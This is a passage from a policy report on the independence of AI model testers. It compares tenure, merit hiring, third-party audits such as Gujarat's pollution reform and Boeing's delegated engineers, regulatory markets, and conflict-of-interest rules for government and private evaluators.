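The argument applies better to other parts of a regulator's work. An experienced official knows why the agency chose one test over another in an old case, and which of a developer's earlier answers turned out to be incomplete. This knowledge is most valuable inside the agency, though a developer's lawyers might pay for some of it. It also stays useful longer than skill with a particular testing method, and the agency will need it if a case reaches court.

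### Hiring on merit

Merit hiring has better evidence behind it than tenure does. In *Bureaucratic Structure and Bureaucratic Performance in Less Developed Countries*, Rauch and Evans (1999) surveyed experts about the main economic agencies of 35 countries as they were from 1970 to 1990. They measured merit hiring by how many senior officials had passed an entrance examination and how many of the others had degrees. A separate career index covered internal promotion and how long officials stayed. They compared both measures with ratings of each country's bureaucracy by firms that advise foreign investors.

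Countries one standard deviation higher on merit hiring scored about a third of a standard deviation better on corruption, and about half a standard deviation better on bureaucratic quality and delays. The career index had slightly smaller effects when Rauch and Evans tested it alone. When they controlled for merit hiring, the career index no longer had a statistically significant effect on any of the three outcomes. This counts against the value of long careers, but only indirectly against tenure, because the index didn't measure legal protection from dismissal.

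In *The Merit of Meritocratization*, a study of 52 countries, Dahlström, Lapuente and Teorell (2012) also found less corruption where governments hired on merit. They think this happens because officials and politicians then have separate careers. Kolvani and Nistotskaya (2025), in *On Mechanisms of Meritocratic Recruitment*, similarly argue that merit hiring selects competent people and gives officials different interests from those of politicians. If this is right, merit hiring can make officials somewhat more independent of politicians, even without tenure.

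Survey experiments can separate the effects of hiring and job security more cleanly. Researchers describe officials or jobs to public servants, vary the details at random, and compare the responses. Oliveros and Schuster ran one in the Dominican Republic for *Merit, Tenure, and Bureaucratic Behavior*. In their experiment, merit examinations reduced corruption and increased motivation. Job security had neither effect, but it gave officials some independence by making them less likely to do electoral work for politicians.

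Meyer-Sahling, Mikkelsen and Schuster surveyed 7,300 public servants in five countries for *Merit recruitment, tenure protections and public service motivation*. Permanent contracts were associated with higher motivation in two countries, lower motivation in one, and no difference in the other two. These results rely on what public servants reported, which may differ from how they behave at work.

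It is also unclear whether examinations themselves produce the benefit. *Bureaucratic Selection and Weberian Values*, a January 2026 article on Indonesia, compared officials chosen on merit, by lottery and through patronage. Those chosen by lottery did as well as those chosen on merit in tasks that measured commitment to the values of a professional civil service, and both groups did better than the patronage hires. The result suggests that some of the benefit comes from taking the choice away from politicians, though a lottery would be a poor way to choose a virologist. AI testing bodies have moved towards more discretion in hiring, through class approvals in Britain and direct hiring in the United States, so they depend more on managers choosing well.

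### Career managers and political appointees

The Pendleton Act of 1883 set up the framework for merit hiring in US federal jobs. Gailmard and Patty point out that tenure came later, through executive orders over several decades, so the Act's early effects can't show what tenure achieves. Rauch found that American cities that adopted civil service rules in the early twentieth century later spent a larger share of their budgets on roads and sewers. But such rules typically combine examinations with job protection, so his result doesn't separate their effects either.

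*Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis 2007) examined the idea behind the Act with modern data. The George W. Bush administration had graded federal programmes from 0 to 100 on their purpose, planning, management and results. Lewis collected grades for 614 programmes and identified how 242 of the officials in charge had got their posts. Programmes under political appointees scored 5–6 points lower than those under career managers, after he allowed for differences such as programme type and budget.

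Experience appears to explain much of the gap. Managers who had worked in the same bureau before scored about 4–5 points higher, and ten more months in charge added 2–2.5 points. Extra time stopped helping after roughly seven to ten years. Private-sector management experience made no clear difference. Vanderbilt CSDI (2013), a policy brief on later research by Gallo and Lewis, also reports that managers who had been in post longer got better results. The brief's term "managerial tenure" means length of service, which a specialist on a long fixed-term contract could also build up.

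Lewis found the gap of 5–6 points by comparing two kinds of manager, so it does not estimate what happens when career staff lose tenure. This matters for the current American reforms. The Center for Effective Government's *Schedule F* argues that the 2020 plan to remove job protection from policy staff would in essence have turned them into political appointees. They would have become as easy to dismiss as appointees, but would have kept their experience until someone replaced them.

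### Staff turnover and political disagreement

Tenure can prevent the mass replacement of staff after an election, and such replacement has measurable costs. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, studied close mayoral elections in Brazil, where chance largely decides whether a new party takes office. New parties replaced both managers and ordinary staff. Test scores fell by 0.05–0.08 standard deviations in municipal schools but did not change in other local schools. In *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, the same researchers found that a change of party raised the share of new municipal employees by 11 percentage points. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the main results on schools with minor differences.

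These studies measure turnover caused by politics. An AI testing body may lose as many people to better-paid jobs, and tenure doesn't stop anyone from resigning.

Protection also has a drawback, because some officials will always be working for a government they disagree with. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) linked American personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. The party balance among political appointees changed sharply with each new president, but it barely changed among career civil servants. This is good evidence that the American system protected its career staff from political replacement in those years, though it doesn't separate the effect of tenure from that of merit hiring.

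Spenkuch and colleagues studied more than 15,000 procurement officers and about 1.08 million contracts. They compared each officer's results under presidents of the officer's own party and of other parties. Serving under a president of another party increased cost overruns by about 1% of a contract's initial value, or 6% of the average overrun. The effect was concentrated in contracts above $25,000, where an officer's effort probably matters more. Staff surveys suggested that lower morale was the reason.

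This drawback is modest, and replacing the officers who disagree could cause disruption like that seen in Brazil. But AI policy, like complex contracts, depends heavily on judgement, so a tester who thinks the government is ignoring a serious risk or exaggerating one may also put in less effort.

### Evidence on regulators

There is little research on tenure in regulatory agencies, and only about 7% of the programmes in Lewis's study were regulatory. The closest study is *Bureaucratic Structure, Regulatory Quality, and Entrepreneurship in a Comparative Perspective*, which tests both merit hiring and tenure protection across countries. It links officials' insulation from the day-to-day oversight of individual politicians to regulatory quality and the rate at which new businesses start. These are reasonable measures of how well a country regulates business in general, but they are weak evidence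 of whether a technical regulator would notice a hidden danger.

Economic forecasting may be a better comparison, because forecasters also make technical judgements that politicians would like to influence. Lewis reports that he, Krause and Douglas studied revenue forecasts by American states and found that the most accurate agencies combined the two kinds of staff, with either an appointed director leading career employees or a career director leading employees without job protection. Other studies of federal agencies found no difference in the accuracy of current-year forecasts.

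This gives some support to mixed teams, but AI testing lacks the prompt feedback that forecasting has. A state learns within a year or so how much tax it collected, but if testers wrongly report that a model is safe, nobody may find out until someone misuses it.

### What tenure doesn't protect

A government that dislikes an agency's findings can respond in several ways without dismissing anyone, and guarding against most of them requires a separate safeguard.

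| What the government can do | Does staff tenure help? | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss a tester over a result | Yes | Tenure, or another ban on dismissal without good cause |
| Move a tester to other work | Only partly; it may protect pay but not the assignment | A right to challenge reassignments |
| Cut the budget | No | Funding agreed for several years |
| Replace the director | Not unless the director is protected too | A fixed term with limited grounds for dismissal |
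| Stop publication | No | A legal duty to publish by a deadline |
| Send reports to a political office first | No | A law that also requires reports to parliament |

In 2026, the American AI testing centre lost its director, stopped publishing its reports and came under closer White House direction. Even if tenured testers had stayed in their jobs throughout, the reports would still have gone unpublished. Similarly, scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disagreed sharply with the Trump administration over public messaging during the pandemic in 2020, according to Spenkuch and colleagues. Job protection can help scientists object, but it doesn't give them control over what the government tells the public.

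Tenure can still make some of these tactics harder to hide. A tester with a secure job can refuse to change a score, keep a record of the original, and answer a parliamentary committee's questions later. If the work is classified, she can disclose less, but still more than a successor who never saw the original results.

The other tactics may also damage expertise eventually. In Gailmard and Patty's model, officials learn because they expect to influence policy. If a government protects its testers' jobs but routinely ignores their work, the testers who care most about policy lose their reason to keep learning, and perhaps to stay.

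### The case for political control

Voters can't remove career officials, so they rely on ministers to direct them. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that political appointees do a vital job that most career executives wouldn't enjoy. Lewis found some support for this in the grades for programme purpose and design, where managers who had worked in Congress or the White House scored about 13–14 points higher. They did no better overall, so political experience seems more useful for setting goals than for meeting them.

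Ministers have a good claim to decide which AI risks to test first and how much danger the public should accept, but not to decide what a test found. Some decisions are harder to classify. For example, the number of attempts a model gets at a question can determine whether the model passes, and it depends on how cautious the government wants to be, even though it looks like a technical detail.

Tenure may also protect testers' biases. People who take a large pay cut to test AI models probably have strong views about the technology, much like the zealots in Gailmard and Patty's model, and may choose tests that are likely to confirm those views. A minister who suspects this has a legitimate reason to want to replace them, but a minister who only wants more favorable results could give the same reason. Published test methods would help outsiders tell the two cases apart.

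Poor performance is a more practical problem. Gailmard and Patty accept that tenure takes away one way of motivating staff. In AI testing, even a hard-working official's skills may go out of date. A small testing body with ten specialists it can't retrain or replace would have little room for new ones. The usual answer is to allow dismissal for incompetence but ban it for unwelcome findings. This works only if managers can prove incompetence without spending a year on the case and someone outside the agency can check that incompetence is the real reason.

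### Fixed terms with protection

A protected fixed term is a compromise between tenure and an ordinary temporary contract. The government appoints someone for, say, five years and can dismiss them before then only for cause, such as serious misconduct or failure to do the job. When the term ends, the agency can bring in people with newer skills. AISI's two-year appointments and the EU AI Office's one-year starting contracts are also fixed-term, but they end too soon to give the same security.

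In Lewis's study, programmes whose chiefs served fixed terms scored about 11–12 points higher than others, roughly twice the gap between programmes run by career managers and those run by appointees. This is encouraging, but only 7% of the programmes had such chiefs, and those programmes may have differed in ways he couldn't measure. The result is also about bureau heads, so it may not apply to testers.

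In Lewis's data, managers kept improving for at least seven years, which suggests that a two-year term wastes much of what people learn on the job. The parts of AI testing that change fastest may justify shorter terms than the parts that depend on knowing the agency and its past cases. A director's term should also outlast the government that appointed them, or the protection will end just as a new government has to choose a successor.

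A renewable term brings back political pressure near its end, because the official needs the government's approval to stay. A non-renewable term avoids this, but officials then have to look for another job when it ends, possibly at an AI company. Staggered terms, which Brazil uses for its data protection agency's directors, prevent a new government from replacing the whole leadership at once.

In the United States, the *Slaughter* ruling probably rules out protected terms for the heads of an agency that could fine AI developers.

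## Can private testers and temporary experts be independent of AI companies?

A private laboratory may depend for its next fee on an AI developer that can drop it after a bad report, and a government tester on a two-year contract may hope to work for a developer afterwards. Either could be tempted to judge a model too leniently. The two problems need separate remedies, such as a new way of paying laboratories for the first and a ban on testers joining developers for the second.

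### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on testers paid by the companies they test comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution. The rules already had safeguards. Auditors needed technical degrees and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar anyone who filed false readings.

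Few people trusted the results. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking them all. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test another system. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, left about half under the old rules, and made four changes for the others:

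1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated a random 20% of the readings.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

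Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also sent the colleges to recheck plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the rechecks found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

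The new system cut these false reports by about 80% but didn't end them. Suspiciously many particle readings still fell just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new ones. This makes it unlikely that the experiment simply attracted better auditors, and suggests that a regulator can get honest reports from a firm that files false ones for other clients.

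Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants under the new rules, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The dirtiest plants made almost all the cuts in response to the more accurate audits, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in over 70% of its actions against plants with readings more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of its actions against plants with readings just above the limit.

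Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Paying auditors for accuracy probably had its own effect, because reported pollution jumped when the payments began, even though actual pollution seemed to be falling. The experiment lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually have found ways to collude with the people checking them. The researchers tentatively estimated the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

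Gujarat later adopted much of the new system. According to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development policy, the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* explains that software now matches auditors to plants, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice. Plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price.

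A government could copy most of this for AI. It could charge developers a levy, use the money to pay testing laboratories, and have its own staff repeat a fifth of the tests. Repeat testing would suit question sets better than laboratory trials, which take much longer. But if the laboratory and the government staff both use a test that misses a dangerous ability, their results will agree and the laboratory will still earn its bonus.

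Random assignment would be weaker in such a small market. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, while there are only a handful of frontier developers and few laboratories able to test their models, so a laboratory would know that it was likely to be assigned to the same developer again. Learning how a developer's systems work also takes time, so reassigning laboratories every year would waste effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex work such as financial audits, and the same would make sense for AI.

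### Boeing's engineers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, went further than Gujarat by letting manufacturers' own employees act for it. Under a scheme that began in 2009, Boeing selected and paid engineers who checked on the FAA's behalf that Boeing's designs met safety rules. More than a thousand people at Boeing had this role, and they were supervised by an FAA office with a few dozen staff.

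Boeing's 737 MAX had new flight-control software that could push the nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House transportation committee, found that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Several engineers acting for the FAA knew about this but did not tell the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of engineers in this role said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

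Supporters of delegation can point out that the FAA could not have checked every part of an airliner itself, and that Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best. The committee also criticised the FAA's own managers, who had sometimes overruled their technical experts in Boeing's favour, so replacing every Boeing engineer with a career official would not have removed the pressure.

In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each engineer individually and banned Boeing from interfering with their work. But Boeing remained their employer, and in February 2024 an expert panel that Congress had requested reported that the company could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. A ban on interference is hard to enforce when the company has so many ordinary ways to reward or punish its staff.

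### Outside reviewers of medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States, keeps more of the decision for itself. Under a 1997 law, the maker of a low- or moderate-risk device, such as an ultrasound scanner, can send its application to a private reviewer that the FDA has accredited. The maker chooses the reviewer and negotiates the fee with it. The reviewer may not make or sell devices, or belong to a company that does. It sends the FDA a recommendation, and the FDA then has 30 days to decide.

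For years the FDA routinely repeated much of the reviewers' work. This protected it from lax reviewers but saved little time, so manufacturers had less reason to use the scheme. In an agreement with industry that took effect in 2017, the FDA committed to stop routinely repeating their work and to rely more on training and auditing them. A regulator can save more time by checking less, but it will notice fewer mistakes.

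A related scheme let accredited firms inspect device factories. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2007 that they had carried out only two independent inspections in more than two and a half years. Few manufacturers volunteered, probably because they had to pay for an inspection that could lead to action against them. An optional audit of AI models could have the same problem unless it offers the developer something in return.

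Neither device scheme shows whether private reviewers are as careful as FDA staff. The review scheme excluded the riskiest devices and let manufacturers decide which applications to send to private reviewers, so a simple comparison of results would be misleading. The two schemes are more useful for showing how much a regulator has to do when someone else carries out the review.

### Licensed verifiers and regulatory markets

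The most ambitious proposal for licensed verifiers comes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, calls it a regulatory market. It would work like this:

1. The government sets an outcome. For example, a model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to develop a biological weapon than it already is with other tools.
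2. The government licenses several private regulators, which compete for customers.
3. Every developer must choose one and pay it. The private regulator works out which tests and safeguards would achieve the outcome, and checks that the developer uses them.
4. A developer that satisfies its private regulator also satisfies the government. A developer without one faces penalties.
5. The government checks whether the private regulators are achieving the outcome, and can suspend or withdraw the licence of one that isn't.

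The market is meant to solve a shortage of knowledge and money. Governments don't know which technical rules would make a model safe, and Hadfield thinks finding out will take large-scale private investment. Competing private regulators would have a reason to invent cheaper and better tests. Governments would still need technical staff, though perhaps fewer than if they tested every model themselves.

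Developers might choose the most lenient private regulator. Hadfield accepts that these regulators will want to attract customers, but argues that a lax one risks losing its licence and, with it, every customer. Competing regulators would also have a reason to report a lax rival to the government. She thinks private regulators would probably be no easier for industry to capture than public ones, which already face lobbying, tight budgets and the pull of industry jobs.

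A simple calculation shows how much depends on detection. Suppose that a lax regulator attracts customers worth an extra $4 million a year in profit, and that its licence is worth $40 million in future profits. If *p* is the chance of losing the licence in any year because of its laxity, being lax pays when

4 > 40*p*

or when *p* is below 10%. A government that regularly repeats some of the tests might push the chance above that. A government that waits for a disaster probably won't, because even a dangerous model may cause no disaster for years.

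Gujarat's old system also let companies choose among certified auditors, who could lose their certificates. That threat failed because hardly anyone checked the auditors' readings. Regulatory markets should therefore work best for harms that happen often enough to be counted, such as accidents involving self-driving cars. The risk of a biological attack, one of the main reasons for testing frontier models, is much harder to measure.

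The government's threat to withdraw a private regulator's licence may also be less credible if there are few private regulators. If one of them served three of the largest developers, withdrawing its licence would leave all three looking for a replacement at once. Hadfield wants rules that make it easy for developers to switch regulators, including a right to transfer data. This would help a government remove a bad regulator, but it would also help a developer leave a strict one. To discourage that, the government could allow switches only at fixed times or require developers to explain them publicly.

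The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would stop developers from choosing their own testers, much as Gujarat's reform stopped plants from choosing their own auditors. This would weaken testers' incentive to please developers, but it would also weaken the competition that Hadfield hopes will produce better tests.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it describes four layers of control:

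- measures inside the company that monitor models during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether these measures work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding, and it set no dates at first. After a meeting with the companies on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would form the internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, 2026). The companies also committed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and they aim to hold the first board reviews by then.

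The accord does not define independence or give the government a role in choosing or approving auditors. It also sets no auditor qualifications or test methods and doesn't require companies to publish the results, as the National Law Review points out. There is no deadline for finishing the audits (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A company could therefore comply by hiring a friendly firm in December and giving it several years to finish the audits.

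The auditor mainly assesses whether the company's controls work as the company intends, which is a narrower task than testing whether a model is dangerous. An auditor could truthfully report that a developer ran all its planned biology tests, even if those tests were too easy to reveal a danger. The deadlines make this problem worse because companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to check.

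The accord could still improve on current practice. An outsider with access to internal records may notice problems that no public tester would see, and a board committee will find it harder to ignore a written warning. The companies also plan to develop common standards. But an auditor who reports only to the company has little protection if the company dislikes the report, and if the company later replaces that auditor, the public won't know why.

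### California's two laws

California has written some rules on independence into law. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill on auditors in general and another creating an optional higher status called "independent verification organization". The bills apply to audits of the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law.

AB 1405, the bill on auditors, will require anyone who carries out such audits to register with the state from 2029. Under its main rules, as summarised in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), auditors may not take on an audit if a financial or business interest could reasonably impair their objectivity, and may not assess their own earlier work. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the developer in the previous 12 months. A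 summary of the bill published by CalMatters also lists a ban on negotiating for a job with the company during the audit, and protection for auditors' employees who report wrongdoing.

The other law, SB 813, requires a state agency to set criteria for designating and suspending verifiers. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets a verifier accept market-rate payment from the developer it assesses, provided the payment does not depend on the results. Grounds for suspension include conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and weak cybersecurity. Verifiers must report every year on their methods and on relevant changes to their funding.

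The ban on payment by results addresses the crudest form of pressure on verifiers, but not their need for repeat business. A verifier whose fee doesn't depend on its findings may still expect the developer to go elsewhere next year after a bad report. SB 813 doesn't provide for random assignment or a central fund, or require anyone to repeat a sample of the tests. The agency could perhaps add some of these safeguards through its criteria. It must consult AI developers and include engineers from competing companies in its working groups, which should make the standards more practical but gives the industry a say in how strict they are.

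Developers don't have to hire a verifier. SB 813 gives them a modest reason to do so, because if someone sues over harm from a model, the court must treat an audit under the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive. A developer would therefore prefer a verifier likely to give a favourable audit. Courts could reduce this problem by asking who chose the verifier and whether another one had refused to approve the model.

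Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the agency to publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027. He also asked for advice on whether frontier developers should have to host verifiers permanently in their laboratories. On-site verifiers would see more of what happens before a release, but they would also spend every day with the people they assess. If the developer also paid them, they would begin to resemble Boeing's engineers.

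The schemes differ in how much power they give the company:

| Scheme | Who chooses the tester? | Who pays? | Does anyone repeat the work? | What can happen to a lax tester? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | Hardly ever | Loss of certificate, though the threat had little effect |
| Gujarat experiment | A random draw | A central fund | Yes, for 20% of readings | Lower pay in the second year |
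| Boeing engineers acting for the FAA | Boeing, now with FAA approval | Boeing | The FAA can review their work | The FAA can remove them |
| Private review of medical devices | The manufacturer, from accredited reviewers | The manufacturer | Once routine; the FDA has agreed to do it less | Loss of accreditation |
| Regulatory markets | The developer, from licensed firms | The developer | Depends on government oversight | Loss of licence and all customers |
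| California's verifiers | The developer | Usually the developer, whatever the result | The law doesn't require it | Suspension or loss of designation |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | No provision | No provision |

### Experts who change sides

Public funding does less to make testers independent when they expect to change employers. The revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the companies it oversees, could make officials lenient because they want to please a future employer, or stricter because tough, skilful investigators are worth hiring. Studies have found evidence of both effects.

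Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied examiners at the US patent office, many of whom leave to join law firms that apply for patents. They found that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient towards other firms they might have joined. The effect was strongest when firms were hiring. It held for applications that the office had in effect assigned to examiners at random, so better applications from the favoured firms do not explain it. Other inventors later cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests they were of lower quality.

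Patent examiners are mostly permanent federal employees. Their job security didn't prevent the leniency, because they were tempted by better jobs elsewhere rather than afraid of losing the ones they had. Giving AI testers tenure therefore wouldn't remove this risk, although it might persuade some to stay.

The evidence from finance is more favourable. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) examines financial firms that hired people from their regulators. In the quarter after a hire, measures of the firms' risk fell and their risk management increased. The study found little evidence that officials had done favours in return for jobs, and firms seem to have valued former regulators for their skill. But it mostly examines what happened at firms after the move, so it could miss a favour that left no trace in the regulator's records.

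In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Lawyers who later joined private law firms generally got tougher results, such as recovering more of the losses and being more likely to name the chief executive as a defendant. The pattern was less reassuring for some groups, including lawyers who left for firms that defended clients against the SEC and those based in Washington.

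The results may differ because SEC lawyers' work is more visible than patent examiners' work. When an SEC lawyer wins a difficult case, law firms in the field can see it. A patent examiner makes thousands of small decisions that few people other than the applicant see. None of the studies tested this explanation directly, and the jobs differ in other ways.

Secrecy may make the revolving door more dangerous in AI testing. A tester who publishes a clever way around a model's safeguards can impress every developer, universities and other governments. If the report stays secret, the model's developer may be the only potential employer that knows about the finding. Because the American centre no longer publishes its reports, its testers may have less to gain from being strict than testers at AISI.

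These studies contain little about people who come from industry. A former OpenAI engineer knows how such a company builds its models and where its staff might overlook a weakness. She may also share its assumptions about which risks matter, or want her old team to look good. If she left after a quarrel, she may instead be biased against the company. Governments need such people, so they have to work out which decisions to keep away from them.

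### Recusal, divestment and cooling-off periods

**Recusal** means staying out of a case because of a personal interest in it. US federal employees commit a crime if they take part in a matter that affects their own finances, unless an exemption applies. The same law applies if the matter affects the finances of a company with which they are negotiating for a job. Under separate ethics rules, new employees should normally stay out of cases involving their former employer for a year, or two years if it gave them an unusually large payment when they left. The criminal law generally doesn't cover a contractor's staff, so an agency has to put similar conditions in the contract.

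Recusing a tester from one AI company's cases may not be enough. If a former OpenAI employee still owns shares in the company, a damaging report on a Google model could make those shares more valuable. She may therefore have to stay away from competitors' models too, which would leave her almost nothing to test. She could still build general testing tools, but the people using them would need to check that the tools don't favour OpenAI. South Korea's institute has only six technical evaluators, so losing even two from a case would be serious.

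**Divestment** removes the financial interest by making the employee sell her shares. It lets her work on more cases, but it can be very expensive for someone from an AI company. Suppose an engineer sells $2 million of shares to take a two-year government job, and the price then doubles. She has given up another $2 million, several times what the government would pay her. She may also have to give up shares she would have received by staying at the company.

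American officials who have to sell shares can postpone capital gains tax if they reinvest the money in approved assets, such as government bonds or diversified funds, but they still miss any later growth in the shares. Selling can also be difficult when the company isn't listed on a stock exchange, because employees may have to wait for the company to arrange a sale. Until an official can sell, the agency can limit her to work that doesn't affect the company or its competitors. Putting the shares in a blind trust doesn't help until the trustee sells them, because she knows what the trust contains before then.

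A government could also let specialists who own shares in AI companies serve as advisers. They could suggest tests and explain how a developer's systems work, while people without shares choose the tests and judge the results. The government could then use some of the specialists' knowledge, but this arrangement wouldn't work for someone hired to run the testing programme.

A **cooling-off period** delays an official's move from government to industry. Most US federal rules don't ban former officials from taking a job, but restrict what they may do in it, such as representing the new employer in a case they worked on. Bank supervision is stricter, and an examiner who had senior responsibility for a particular bank may not take paid work from it for a year after leaving the regulator. At the EU's AI Office, even contract staff must report a new job taken within two years of leaving. The Commission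 can forbid the job if it relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the Commission's interests.

A long ban weakens the temptation because the developer must wait to hire the tester, and by then her knowledge of its case will matter less. It also makes temporary government jobs much less attractive. Suppose a tester earns $150,000 a year for two years and could then earn $500,000 at a developer. If a one-year ban means she works at a university for $150,000 instead, she loses $350,000, more than the $300,000 the government paid her. Compensating her fully would more than double the cost of employing her.

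The ban could cover only the developers whose models a tester evaluated, just as the rule for bank examiners covers only the banks they examined. But a specialist who attacks safeguards at a body like AISI may test models from all the leading companies within two years, so even this narrow rule would exclude most of the jobs she wants. Assigning her to one or two developers would leave more jobs open, but it would also bring her closer to their staff and give her fewer chances to compare models from different companies.

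Another way to limit the cost is to vary the restrictions by seniority. The head of testing, who decides which results go into a report, could accept a paid one-year ban on joining a developer, while a junior engineer who only runs question sets could leave freely after handing over her cases. Both would have to tell their employer as soon as they discussed a job with a developer, and stop working on that developer's models the same day. Managers would also need to review their recent work on that developer, because the patent examiners were lenient even before they had job offers.

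## Which tasks should go to officials and which to outsiders?

Officials and outsiders both have weaknesses as testers, so most proposals divide the work between them. The proposals differ on which tests officials should run themselves and how much they can safely leave to outsiders.

### How nine other industries divide the work

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing systems. Eight are American, including those for aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. The ninth is the EU's system for large online platforms. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where an accident could badly hurt people outside the company, the risks were uncertain, checking the company's claims was expensive, and the audit revealed sensitive information. For example, officials take part in every stage of certifying an aircraft, but they leave radio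 devices to private auditors and only check the auditors.

The study turns this pattern into three questions for anyone designing a new system:

1. **How critical is the task?** A critical audit should go to a public body or to an auditor it appoints. Developers may choose their own auditor only if experts understand the risk well and a standard test for it exists.
2. **Who can do it efficiently?** This depends on who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them, and on how many audits there are. Officials can inspect a few nuclear plants closely, but they can't examine every new radio device.
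3. **Which auditor suits it?** A rare and sensitive test suits officials, for example, while a routine check that hundreds of companies need suits a private market.

For AI, Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take a direct part in tests that concern critical risks and need deep access to a model, such as to its internal workings. The results of these tests could show a criminal how to misuse the model, and no standard method exists for them. Frontier developers are also few enough for officials to manage the work. Private firms could audit a developer's governance, because they already check documents and lines of responsibility in other industries. They could also do most security audits and run standard question sets on a model's public version. In the biology case, a private laboratory could therefore run the question set on the public version, while officials, or experts they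 appoint, tested the version without safeguards.

Stein and colleagues estimated how many staff this would take by counting the people who do comparable work at American regulators and scaling the numbers to an AI industry worth $25 billion, the estimated size of the US industry in 2024.

| Regulated field | Actual staff | Scaled to the AI industry of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation safety | 1,800 | 600–900 |
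| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |

By one estimate, a country like the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff. In aviation and medical devices, 70–90% of the staff are technical specialists, and an AI regulator that ran its own tests would probably need a similar share.

The scaled figures range from 100 to 2,000, so "hundreds" is only a rough guide. The nuclear estimate multiplies a team of 40 by at least 30. The method also assumes that a regulator's work grows with the industry's revenue, which Stein and colleagues admit may be wrong. If six developers doubled their sales without releasing more models, the estimate would double even though the number of tests stayed the same. The AI industry has grown a great deal since 2024, so the same calculation today would give a much larger number for reasons that may have little to do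 with testing.

More fundamentally, the study describes what regulators do but doesn't measure whether it works. Aviation is one of its main examples of heavy public involvement, yet Boeing's own engineers did much of the checking on the 737 MAX.

The study also doesn't establish how critical AI is. It scores each field from 1 to 3 on features such as uncertainty, possible harm and market concentration. Company accounts average 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. AI could score from 1.7 to 2.86, a range that includes six of the nine fields. Someone who thinks the risks are modest could use the same three questions to argue for mostly private testing.

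### Three bills before Congress

Three American bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. But they divide the testing differently, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

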